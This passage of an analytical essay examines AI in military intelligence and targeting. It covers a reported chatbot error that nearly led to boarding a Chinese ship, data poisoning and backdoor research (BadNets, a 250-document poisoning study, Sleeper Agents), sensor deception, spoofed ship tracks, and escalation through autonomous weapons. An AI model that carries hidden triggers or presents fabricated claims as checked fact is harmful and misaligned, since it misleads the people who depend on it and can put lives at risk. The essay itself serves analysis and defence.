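In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the story public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article relies on four anonymous sources, and every later account depends on it.

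An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

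The second use of AI probably did more damage than the first. An officer who saw the claim in a chat window might have asked where it came from, but in a standard report it looked as if someone had already checked. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, also notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional.

According to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned boarding, unnamed officials examined the report more closely and found that it came partly from a chatbot. The military then called off the operation.

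One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The first claim is hard to check because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The second may be too strong, since the bombing in Belgrade killed three Chinese citizens and drew stone-throwing crowds to the American embassy in Beijing without starting a war between the two countries. Boarding the ship would still have been a serious miscalculation in the middle of another war, with China much stronger than at the time of the Belgrade bombing.

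False intelligence about Chinese cargo also predates chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The chatbot reduced the work needed to produce a convincing report, since one analyst could do in a short session what would once have needed several people, any of whom might have objected.

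Analysts may also grow less careful as they use such tools. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school that found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and may follow an answer even when they know it is wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that flattering chatbots give users false confidence. These results concern chatbot users in general, and intelligence analysts have more training in doubting sources. But The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed services have no shared guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

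### Poisoned training data

Nobody appears to have planted the false claim about the ship, but an enemy can corrupt the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves, which is called data poisoning. Unlike sending false signals to a working sensor, data poisoning takes place before the model enters service.

Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so ordinary tests reveal it. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is much harder to find because the model behaves normally unless its input contains a rare feature chosen by the attacker. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this with road signs in *BadNets* (2017). Their software recognised ordinary signs about as well as a clean version did, but it mistook stop signs with a small sticker for speed-limit signs more than 90 per cent of the time. A drone with a similar backdoor could recognise every tank in its tests and then overlook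 tanks that carry a certain mark.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a large experiment on how much training data an attacker has to corrupt. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

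About 250 such documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so under the fixed-share assumption it should have taken more than 5,000 documents. The 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

This result removes one reason for confidence in large models, but it provides little direct evidence about weapons. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones and handled text, whereas a drone's recognition software handles images. Gibberish is also simple to teach and easy to notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which is fairly easy when a company collects text from the public web but much harder when an army labels its own photographs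 on a closed network. The army loses some of that protection if it starts from a public model, because it inherits whatever the model has already learned.

Retraining may not remove a trigger either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted triggers in language models and then applied standard safety training. Many of the triggers survived, and one kind of training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

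No public record appears to show that an army has used a weapon containing a poisoned model. That is only mildly reassuring, because if a hidden trigger made a drone overlook a tank, the failure would look like any other miss.

If a system looks things up as it works, an attacker may not need to tamper with its training data. The chatbot in the ship incident mixed public information with secret intelligence, so somebody could in principle have misled it by publishing a false document.

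### One record, many machines

If 200 drones each carry a separately made map with a 1 per cent chance of leaving out a certain hospital, an average of two drones per mission will have a faulty map. If all 200 carry copies of one map with the same chance of error, the average is still two, but no drone has the fault in 99 missions out of 100, and all 200 have it in the other.

The shared map is much more dangerous on that one mission. Software or a supervisor might notice if two drones identified a building differently from the other 198, but if all 200 make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. This common-mode failure begins in the data, and people who test the drones may never see it, because the drones themselves work. The enemy would also find it hard to believe that 200 drones attacked a hospital by mistake.

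But keeping databases apart, the obvious remedy, can also leave errors in place, as Minab shows. The correct information existed in 2019 but did not reach the target list because the two systems were not connected. Shared databases spread corrections as quickly as errors, so it matters a great deal whether someone is responsible for correcting the data. Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

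Opponents can also rely on the same data without meaning to. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using Claude to track American naval forces from public sources, including ships' transponder identifiers and commercial satellite imagery. American analysts use public information too. If a transponder record puts a ship in the wrong place, both sides' systems could act on the same error, and neither side would discover it by watching the other.

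### What checking costs

A provenance check covers where a claim came from, when somebody last confirmed it, and what has happened to it since. Such a check stopped the boarding once officials looked into the sources of the finished report. The check would have been easier if a label on the report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but Schuler, citing CNN, notes that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

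Independent confirmation requires a second source that could not have copied the first. Sources that share a flaw fail together, as the Patriot's safeguards did. The reviewers in 1999 had several databases, but these were not independent sources for the location of the Chinese embassy. A person who had been to the embassy, or a recent Belgrade telephone directory, would have been a better check.

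Both checks take time. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that AI may pick targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an analyst needs half an hour to examine a fresh image and trace a record back to its source, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 analysts. That is feasible for a planned campaign against buildings, because they don't move and staff can check them before the first day. Half an hour is too long for a missile launcher that is about to drive away. A gun crew with six seconds to stop a drone has no time to check anything, so somebody has to verify the data in its system beforehand.

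The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancies to a person. This would cost almost nothing per target and might well have flagged a school in Minab. But if CNN's sources are right, software was already displaying alerts about old intelligence, and people ignored them.

A stricter design would block old records until somebody renewed them. With a five-year limit, the Minab site would have dropped off the target list even if nobody had read the analyst's note. But the rule would also remove many real military sites whose records nobody had found time to renew, and commanders in a hurry would press for permission to override it.

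## Decoys, false signals and other deception of sensors

Even when a weapon's target list is accurate and up to date, an enemy can mislead the weapon through what its sensors pick up in battle. Geist and Blumenthal point out in *Military Deception* (2019) that Clausewitz saw deception as a last resort for commanders. In his day a convincing deception took time and troops that a general usually needed elsewhere. With drones, radio transmitters and software, many kinds of deception now take little time and few troops.

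An army can hide a tank from sensors under netting that conceals its heat and radar echo, or imitate one with an inflatable copy. Flooding means sending so many decoys that a defender may be unable to check or shoot every approaching object, even if it knows that many are decoys. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, and a receiver can usually detect the loss. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver takes for real ones. It can be more dangerous than jamming for an autonomous weapon, because the weapon may carry on normally with a wrong position. An adversarial input is a small change, such as a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof, that makes a classifier err even though a person would still recognise the object.

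Armies are preparing to use these methods against AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops learn to change the way their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that enemy software misidentifies them. One Chinese company advertises an inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts (Defense One, 2025). Advertisements and training plans don't show how well these methods work, so figures from wars are more useful.

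### Decoy drones in mass attacks

Russia launched 54,538 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, and about two in five were decoys (Anokhin, 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). Ukraine began publishing separate figures for decoys only in September, so the share for earlier months is an estimate. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that decoys still made up 35 to 40 per cent of large raids in 2026. Decoys copy the radar signature and flight profile of armed drones, and an interceptor that chases a decoy is unavailable to stop an armed drone.

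In a hypothetical raid, 500 drones, 300 armed and 200 decoys, attack a city with 400 interceptors that never miss. Without the decoys, the defenders would destroy all 300 armed drones and have 100 interceptors left. If they cannot tell the two kinds apart, they destroy about 240 armed drones and 60 get through. Software that recognised 80 per cent of the decoys, but mistook 5 per cent of the armed drones for decoys, would cut that number to about nine if the defenders fired their spare interceptors at drones it had classed as decoys.

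Russia can undermine this sorting by arming its decoys. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described an enlarged Gerbera decoy with a 25-kilogram warhead and a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors. A classifier that had learned to ignore Gerberas would let this armed version through.

The raid data do not clearly show how much decoys help armed drones get through. On the night of 26 to 27 December 2025 Russia launched 519 drones, 300 of them armed, and made 25 hits. The hit rate for armed drones was 8 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the whole month. Anokhin finds that mass raids generally have the lowest hit rates. In February 2026 Ukraine intercepted at least 89 per cent of the drones on each of the four nights when Russia launched around 400, slightly better than the month's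 average, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

These figures don't prove that decoys fail. Small raids often hit places near the front, where the drones have less distance to cover, while mass raids go deeper and usually accompany missiles. Anokhin thinks the drones in mass raids are mainly meant to exhaust the defences so that the missiles get through, which a drone hit rate would not measure. Shooting down a decoy also normally counts as an interception, which makes the defence look more effective than it is.

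By late 2026 speed had become a bigger problem for Ukraine. In one week of November, 255 jet-powered Shaheds got past its forces, compared with about 70 drones of all other types (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

### Interference with satellite navigation

Signals from navigation satellites are faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Todd Humphreys explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) that many ships receive only the original civilian GPS signal, which is simple to jam or spoof with freely available tools. Ships also use GPS to synchronise their clocks and regulate their radar, so interference can affect equipment not used for navigation.

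GPS interference affected about 1,600 vessels in the Persian Gulf in June 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025). It rose sharply when the war with Iran began. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* puts the world total for the first quarter of 2026 at 978,000 jamming events, 98 per cent of them in the Gulf. Windward sells ship-tracking services, and one ship can account for many events. On 7 March alone, the company counted more than 1,650 affected vessels across the region.

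Much of this interference was obvious. Navigation screens showed supertankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant (Scientific American, *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*). One tanker reported a speed of 102.2 knots, when ships of its type do about 16 (Defense Mirror, *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz*). A simple rule could reject such readings. But on 10 March, vessels near the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were not (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*). Software monitoring the strait for unusual movements would have had more trouble dismissing those tracks.

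Two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, turned back in April 2024 because of GPS interference, and the airline suspended the route for a month. In Ukraine, both armies jam drones on a large scale. Russia has responded by fitting Shaheds with 16-element antennas that resist jamming, and Anokhin lists these antennas among the reasons for the Shaheds' improved results. Another response is to build drones that need neither satellites nor an operator, like the ones in Zaporizhzhia that carried terrain images for navigation. Jamming therefore protects people from some drones but also gives armies a reason to build autonomous ones.

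### Warships that were not there

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to help avoid collisions. In February 2021 nine Swedish warships appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, found a pattern that set these messages apart from real ones and searched a global database for it. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes the suspect tracks he found for nearly 100 warships, almost all American or European, over about 11 months.

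Bergman confirmed 15 cases by comparing the tracks with satellite images. For example, AIS showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships off the Irish coast in September 2020, but none of the six appeared in an image from the same day. Another suspect track, which put an American destroyer four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad, was too brief for any satellite to have photographed the spot.

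On 18 and 19 June 2021, Automatic Identification System (AIS) data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but a live webcam showed Defender still in Odessa. On 23 June, Defender did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied.

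In the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, played down the danger, saying that warships would never use AIS in times of tension and war. But Defender was using it on 23 June, probably to show that it was passing through peacefully. Bergman worries that if the ship had kept AIS off, somebody could have published a false track that showed it closer to the shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

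### Adversarial inputs outside the laboratory

Researchers have found it easy to fool image classifiers under controlled conditions. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. They didn't need to poison the training data, but they had full access to the classifier.

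Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks against the sign recognition in cars that people can buy. Some attacks worked every time against a particular system, but success rates overall were much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to conceal a sign has to prevent recognition during the car's whole approach.

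A drone's camera has a similar advantage, since it takes hundreds of pictures on its way to a target. Distance also makes the camera harder to fool. In the earlier example of a camera that reduces a 730-metre-wide scene to 640 pixels, each pixel covers more than a metre, so a pattern with details ten centimetres wide would disappear. Mud, rain and shadow can alter the pattern too.

It is uncertain how much this protects real weapons. In 2024 DARPA gave the Pentagon's AI office defensive tools from GARD, an earlier programme on the problem, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD's successor, SABER, is assembling a team to attack military AI under realistic conditions. When DARPA wrote *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks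 in operational settings, and the document calls the risks to battlefield systems "largely unknown".

SABER's team also has to consider several sensors at once. Its test machines include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and an aircraft with colour and thermal cameras, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract for the programme in February 2026, but no success rates from the programme appear to be public yet. Until they are, the lack of known battlefield attacks gives little reason for confidence, because few people have been able to look for them.

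### Geist's argument that AI will thicken the fog

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. Military planners have long hoped that enough sensors and computing power would let a commander see everything on the battlefield, but Geist argues that computers cannot be relied on to do this.

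Lin (2025) argues in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that anyone who combines reports from many sources needs a theory of which ones to discount. The reports cannot supply that theory, since any report about the reliability of the others may itself be false. A wrong theory can make the final picture worse than discounting nothing would.

Decoys also add to the computation. A radar that detects ten objects in one sweep and ten in the next has to match each object in the first sweep to one in the second, and there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them. Ten decoys raise the number to about 2.4 billion billion. For two sweeps, a fast method finds the best pairing without trying them all. With three or more sets of readings, from further sweeps or other sensors, no known method is fast in every case. So although an extra sensor can rule out false pictures of the battlefield, it can also make the true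 one harder to compute.

Lin, who admires the book, notes two limits to this argument. The mathematics concerns the worst case, and real battles may be easier. A system can also settle for an approximate answer, which takes far less computing but depends on assumptions about the problem. Geist and Blumenthal think an enemy could exploit those assumptions.

They call an automated planner of deception a "fog of war machine." It could pair one program that generates false radar or radio signatures with another that tries to detect the fakes, so that each improves against the other. The hiding side has a big advantage because it can study its own missile launchers as closely as it likes, while the searching side has few confirmed examples to learn from. The hider can even add artificial-looking flaws to its genuine signals so that software built to spot fakes rejects them.

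### Whether more sensors solve the problem

Several analysts expect AI to make hiding and deception harder. The political scientist Paul Bracken has suggested that AI will combine many kinds of sensor, making them much more effective together than each is alone. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, worries that even mobile missiles and submarines will become easy to find. A decoy that looks real on camera may be too cold to fool a thermal sensor or may give the wrong radar echo, and making one that fools all three costs more.

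How much using several sensors helps depends on how the system combines their readings. The table uses invented figures for three independent sensors. A decoy fools each sensor half the time, and each sensor misses a camouflaged real launcher 20 per cent of the time.

| Rule for accepting a target | Decoys accepted | Real launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors must agree | 12.5% | 48.8% |
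| Two must agree | 50% | 10.4% |
| One is enough | 87.5% | 0.8% |

The strict rule rejects most decoys, but it lets an enemy save a real launcher by fooling only one sensor. Good software weighs the strength of each reading and usually does better than these simple votes, though it faces the same trade-off. The figures also assume that the sensors fail independently. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues (2021) shaped ordinary road objects so that a self-driving system missed them with both its camera and its laser scanner. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

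Satellite images exposed the false ship tracks, which is good evidence that a second source is valuable. But the radar satellite Bergman used passes over a given part of Europe only about every other day, and his investigation took months. A weapon with six seconds to decide can compare readings only from the sensors it already has.

Geist seems right about a state that has years to conceal its submarines and mobile missiles. As Lin remarks, such a state would adapt as its rival learned to find them. The case for sensors is stronger at close range, where a drone can look at an inflatable launcher from several sides. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* takes a middle view, that AI finds objects in clutter faster and better than people do but is also easy to fool.

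Better hiding could make war less likely, because a government that cannot find all of its rival's nuclear missiles has less reason to try a surprise attack. It could also make governments more nervous, since neither side could be sure what the other had. Geist and Blumenthal expect this to undermine even sincere efforts at openness, because each side would have to consider that the other might be staging a display.

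### What a deceiver cannot foresee

Deception can succeed and still produce a result the deceiver did not want. Someone jamming a drone knows at most that it will lose its signal. The drone may then crash, circle, turn back or fly on using its own estimate of its position, depending on code the enemy keeps secret. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones, many of them Gerbera decoys, entered Poland. Belarus's military said jamming had sent them off course, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. Belarus is Russia's ally and had an interest in the innocent explanation, but a drone that strayed and one sent on purpose can leave much the same physical evidence.

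A deceived weapon may end up where there are civilians. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn (2026) considers an army that uses false signals to convince an enemy that its forces are in a place where civilians live, which the enemy may then bomb. Misleading an enemy is a lawful and very old method of war, as when the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy on D-Day. Corn thinks an army that takes control of an enemy weapon and directs it at civilians is responsible for the attack. It is much harder to hold an army responsible if it has only misled the enemy about the battlefield, and a rule that held it responsible might relieve the deceived attacker of its own duty to check its targets.

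Decoys can also provoke a larger reply than the attack warranted. If a defender's system counts all 500 drones in the example raid as armed, it overestimates the attack by two-thirds. In the toy model, where each side responds with 0.95 times the force it perceives, this error raises the feedback gain from 0.90 to 1.50. Russia adds decoys to use up interceptors, but against an enemy that retaliated automatically, the same decoys would bring more missiles in return.

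### False signals from a third party

The deceiver may also be a third party. Suppose it sends a coastal battery a false missile track that appears to come from a foreign frigate, and the battery automatically fires at the ship. The third party needs no further deception, because that missile and every later attack are real. Each crew could honestly accuse the other of starting the fight, since the battery's logs would show that the frigate fired first and the frigate's logs would show an unprovoked attack.

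There appears to be no public record of anyone making two armed forces fight in this way, and it would be difficult. The false track would have to agree with the battery's other sensors, and the culprit could not control how far the fighting went. But attackers have framed others for cyberattacks. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

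Nobody has publicly established who faked the ship tracks of 2021. Some experts suspected Russia, though two of the warships with suspect tracks were Russian. The suspect tracks also showed 11 warships from NATO and allied countries entering Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. Bergman told the BBC that he saw a clear focus on such places but did not know who was responsible. Euronews (2021) reports that Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, took the false visit to Sevastopol as a warning to the British and Dutch crews. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* considers two possible motives, mischief and an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent before the real transit. Anyone who believed the false track would have seen Defender's voyage on 23 June as its second approach to Crimea in a week.

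## How a machine's mistake can escalate a conflict

When an autonomous weapon fires on an aircraft because of a false track or a faulty label, the aircraft's government sees the shot but usually doesn't know about the error. What happens next depends largely on what its leaders think the shot meant.

### One shot over a disputed strait

Suppose countries A and B both claim a strait, and each patrols it with four armed drones that are allowed to defend themselves without human approval. One of B's drones turns sharply toward A's patrol to avoid a flock of birds. A's software scores the turn 0.91 for "attack run", just over its threshold of 0.90, and one of A's drones shoots it down. Two seconds later, B's other three drones return fire, as their rules allow, and destroy two of A's drones.

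B's officers learn of the fight when a video feed goes dark. They have a few seconds of data, which show A firing first but do not show the birds. Their government has to decide whether somebody in A ordered the shot, the software made an error, or a third party hacked the drone. If ministers conclude that somebody ordered it, they may bomb the airfield that A's drones came from. A's records indicate that its drone fired to defend itself, so A's leaders will probably see the raid as an outrage and retaliate.

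The shot is accidental escalation. The raid is deliberate but based on a miscalculation about what A intended. The sequence can stop at any of its five steps.

| Step | What could stop the chain there |
|---|---|
| A's drone mistakes the turn for an attack and fires | A higher threshold, or a rule to move away before firing |
| B's other drones return fire | A rule to accept the loss of a drone |
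| B's government concludes that A ordered the shot | An early explanation from A that B can check |
| B bombs the airfield | A decision to protest, or to reply without killing anyone |
| A retaliates for the raid | A's leaders learning in time that their own drone fired first by mistake |

If each step has an even chance of following the one before it, only one sharp turn in 32 leads to A's retaliation. The real chances are unknown, and one fault can affect several steps. Jamming, for example, could prevent B from calling off its drones and A from finding out what its own patrol did.

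### Too little time for leaders to intervene

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine two drone swarms close to each other during a severe political crisis. The software on each side has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second. A malfunction, an unexpected move or a glint of sunlight misread as a rocket flame could set off the shooting.

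During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems wrongly reported nuclear attacks several times, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because someone had loaded a training tape by accident. Each time, people checked again and held back. They had 10 to 30 minutes to do so if the threat was a ballistic missile and several hours if it was a bomber. If autonomous weapons exchange fire for only four seconds, people have no time to make such a check before it ends.

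Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also count time among the reasons the Cold War's smaller wars did not turn into a war between the great powers. They credit "successful, and sometimes barely successful, management" of a danger that was always high, and say this management relied on direct communication and on having hours to decide. This is a judgement from history rather than a measurement, but the hotline between Moscow and Washington would have been of little use if leaders had no time to use it.

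This argument is convincing for the first two steps over the strait, which no minister could have stopped, but weaker for the air raid. B has to choose targets, load aircraft and fly them there, and a clash that has left five drones in the air does not force B to do this within the hour. Leaders therefore have time to intervene unless they have also automated the larger reply.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe "automated self-defense", in which a state in effect lets a machine start an armed conflict. This could happen through clashes between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, or through automatic responses to cyberattacks. They also consider systems that only advise the people who make the final decision. They forecast that AI will inevitably take a more direct role in decisions to go to war, but most of their examples of current use involve intelligence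 and prediction.

Bad advice can escalate a conflict even when leaders have plenty of time to decide. B's ministers might ask a language model whether A had ordered the shot. Erskine and Miller point out that such a model produces likely text whether or not it is true, but its fluent answers make people more willing to defer to it. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo almost led to a boarding, even though there had been no exchange of fire to rush the decision.

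### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

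Wong described the game in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring or noticing. Instead, the fighting escalated until people died. "It was a different game after that," she said. The machines had escalated in ways the human players didn't expect and couldn't manage, and the report concluded that the autonomous systems' speed had led to inadvertent escalation.

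The game shows that experienced people can imagine such a sequence and get caught up in it, but one game can't show how likely it is, since another group might have stopped earlier. There was no matching game in which the same countries had only crewed forces, so nobody can say how much of the escalation came from speed and how much from putting four rival or nervous states in a crisis. The result of any such exercise also depends heavily on assumptions about how machines that don't yet exist would behave. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios.

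### Signals of restraint

In RAND's wargame, players signaled resolve by changing their systems' autonomy settings. Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from the outside, and that the difference may be a single checkbox on a screen. An opponent would therefore have to rely on the other side's word about which setting was in use.

A captain who wants to calm things down can slow his ship or turn it away, hoping the other captain will understand why. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. If A's two surviving drones turned away after the shooting, a human pilot might take this as a sign that A did not want a fight. Software that had learned only to recognise aircraft and attack runs would have no category for a signal of restraint, and could treat the turn as the start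 of another attack.

Soldiers also signal a country's commitment by being in danger. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a small American garrison on an ally's soil could not stop an invasion, but that its soldiers' deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines the United States replacing its soldiers on the border between North and South Korea with robot sentries. South Korea might then doubt that the United States would fight. RAND's game only partially supported this idea. It suggested that crewed forces may deter better, but also that an ally may not see their replacement as a weaker commitment.

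A country can keep a promise to stop fighting only if it can control its weapons. In another of Leys's invented scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. The two countries agree to a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles, still out of contact, sinks a Chinese cruiser during the peace talks, and China walks out. As in the earlier example of a Harpy that attacks a radar after a ceasefire, the attack happens because no one can call off the weapon.

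### An order, a fault or a hack

After the fight over the strait, A will probably say that its drone malfunctioned. This is true, but A would also have a good reason to say it after a deliberate attack.

Suppose B's ministers think there is a 30 per cent chance that A ordered the shot. They expect A to claim a malfunction after 95 per cent of unordered shots and 80 per cent of ordered ones, so the claim should lower their suspicion only to about 27 per cent. Suppose A then withdraws its patrols from the strait, which the ministers think it would do after 60 per cent of unordered shots but only 5 per cent of ordered ones. Their suspicion should now fall to about 3 per cent. The withdrawal is more convincing because an attacker would be giving up what it was fighting for. However, A can withdraw the patrols only if it is in contact with its drones.

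Physical evidence could show why a machine fired, but it may not survive. Leys describes an American drone that fires first at a Chinese air-defence system because it has classified the system's radar as hostile. Both machines are destroyed, along with the logs that might have explained the shot. If a hacker caused such a shot, the country whose machine fired is also a victim, and a raid on its airfield would punish the wrong country.

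Doubt about whether an attack was intended can also help prevent escalation. In a different scenario, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying politicians, and Russia blames its automatic targeting system. Nobody can check the claim, and Turkey demands American military action. Leys suggests that the United States could accept the excuse because it wants to avoid a war. He reasons that if no one is to blame, there is no one to retaliate against, but he adds that leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible.

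Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving when an AI-directed system causes an accident than when a person does. Their main reason for retaliating may be to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". If that is right, A could make matters worse by truthfully admitting that a machine caused the accident. The article gives no figures for the size of this effect, so it is hard to weigh against Leys's more hopeful idea.

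The Forge uses the Vincennes case to show how a victim can mistake an error for deliberate policy. The United States called the destruction of the airliner an accident, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The resentment has lasted for decades. Yet Iran was exhausted and in no position to take on the United States, and about two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a United Nations resolution calling for a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

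### Fear of losing forces unless they fire first

Altmann and Sauer call the swarms' position a "use-them-or-lose-them situation", and a simple example shows why. Suppose each swarm has 100 drones, each drone has one shot, and four shots in five hit. The swarm that fires first destroys 80 of the other's drones. The remaining 20 fire back and destroy 16, which leaves the first swarm with 84. A swarm that waits keeps all 100 if no attack comes, but only 20 if one does. Software designed only to save as many of its own drones as possible should therefore fire whenever it estimates the chance of an attack at more than 20 per cent.

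When two such swarms face each other, each side's engineers know that a slight suspicion is enough to make the other side fire. This gives them a reason to be suspicious too, which increases the danger for both sides.

However, if the designers treat starting an unnecessary clash as being as bad as losing another 1,000 drones, the threshold rises from 20 to about 94 per cent. Drones are also much easier to give up than crewed ships. Advocates of autonomous weapons argue that a machine has no instinct to save itself, so it can delay returning fire. Armies could build their drones to do this, but a commander whose whole defence is one swarm might not want to lose 80 drones to show that he has good intentions.

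The fear is more serious when the swarm threatens something a state cannot replace. Altmann and Sauer worry that small drones could attack nuclear missiles, command systems or antennas. Even if an attacker had little confidence in such a strike, the possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous. These mechanisms need comparable opponents. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, accept that the mechanisms would not operate against an enemy without such weapons.

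Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution in which American and Chinese uncrewed fleets met in a South China Sea crisis set six years in the future. Naval history and Chinese doctrine both stress the advantage of striking first, which may add to the pressure to escalate. Remote operators also see much less of what is happening than a crew on the spot would.

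### What officers do when they lose a drone

The evidence for escalation so far is mainly arguments, scenarios and a single game. The best experiments on the subject suggest the opposite. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience. Teams of three to five had 30 minutes to recommend to a commander how to respond.

All the teams read a story in which Katunia, a fictional country, shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a fictional American ally. For four teams, chosen at random, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed plane, and all four people aboard died. None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the others did.

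Seven games is a very small sample, but if three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes regardless of which version they read, the chance that all three got the crewed version was only 1 in 35.

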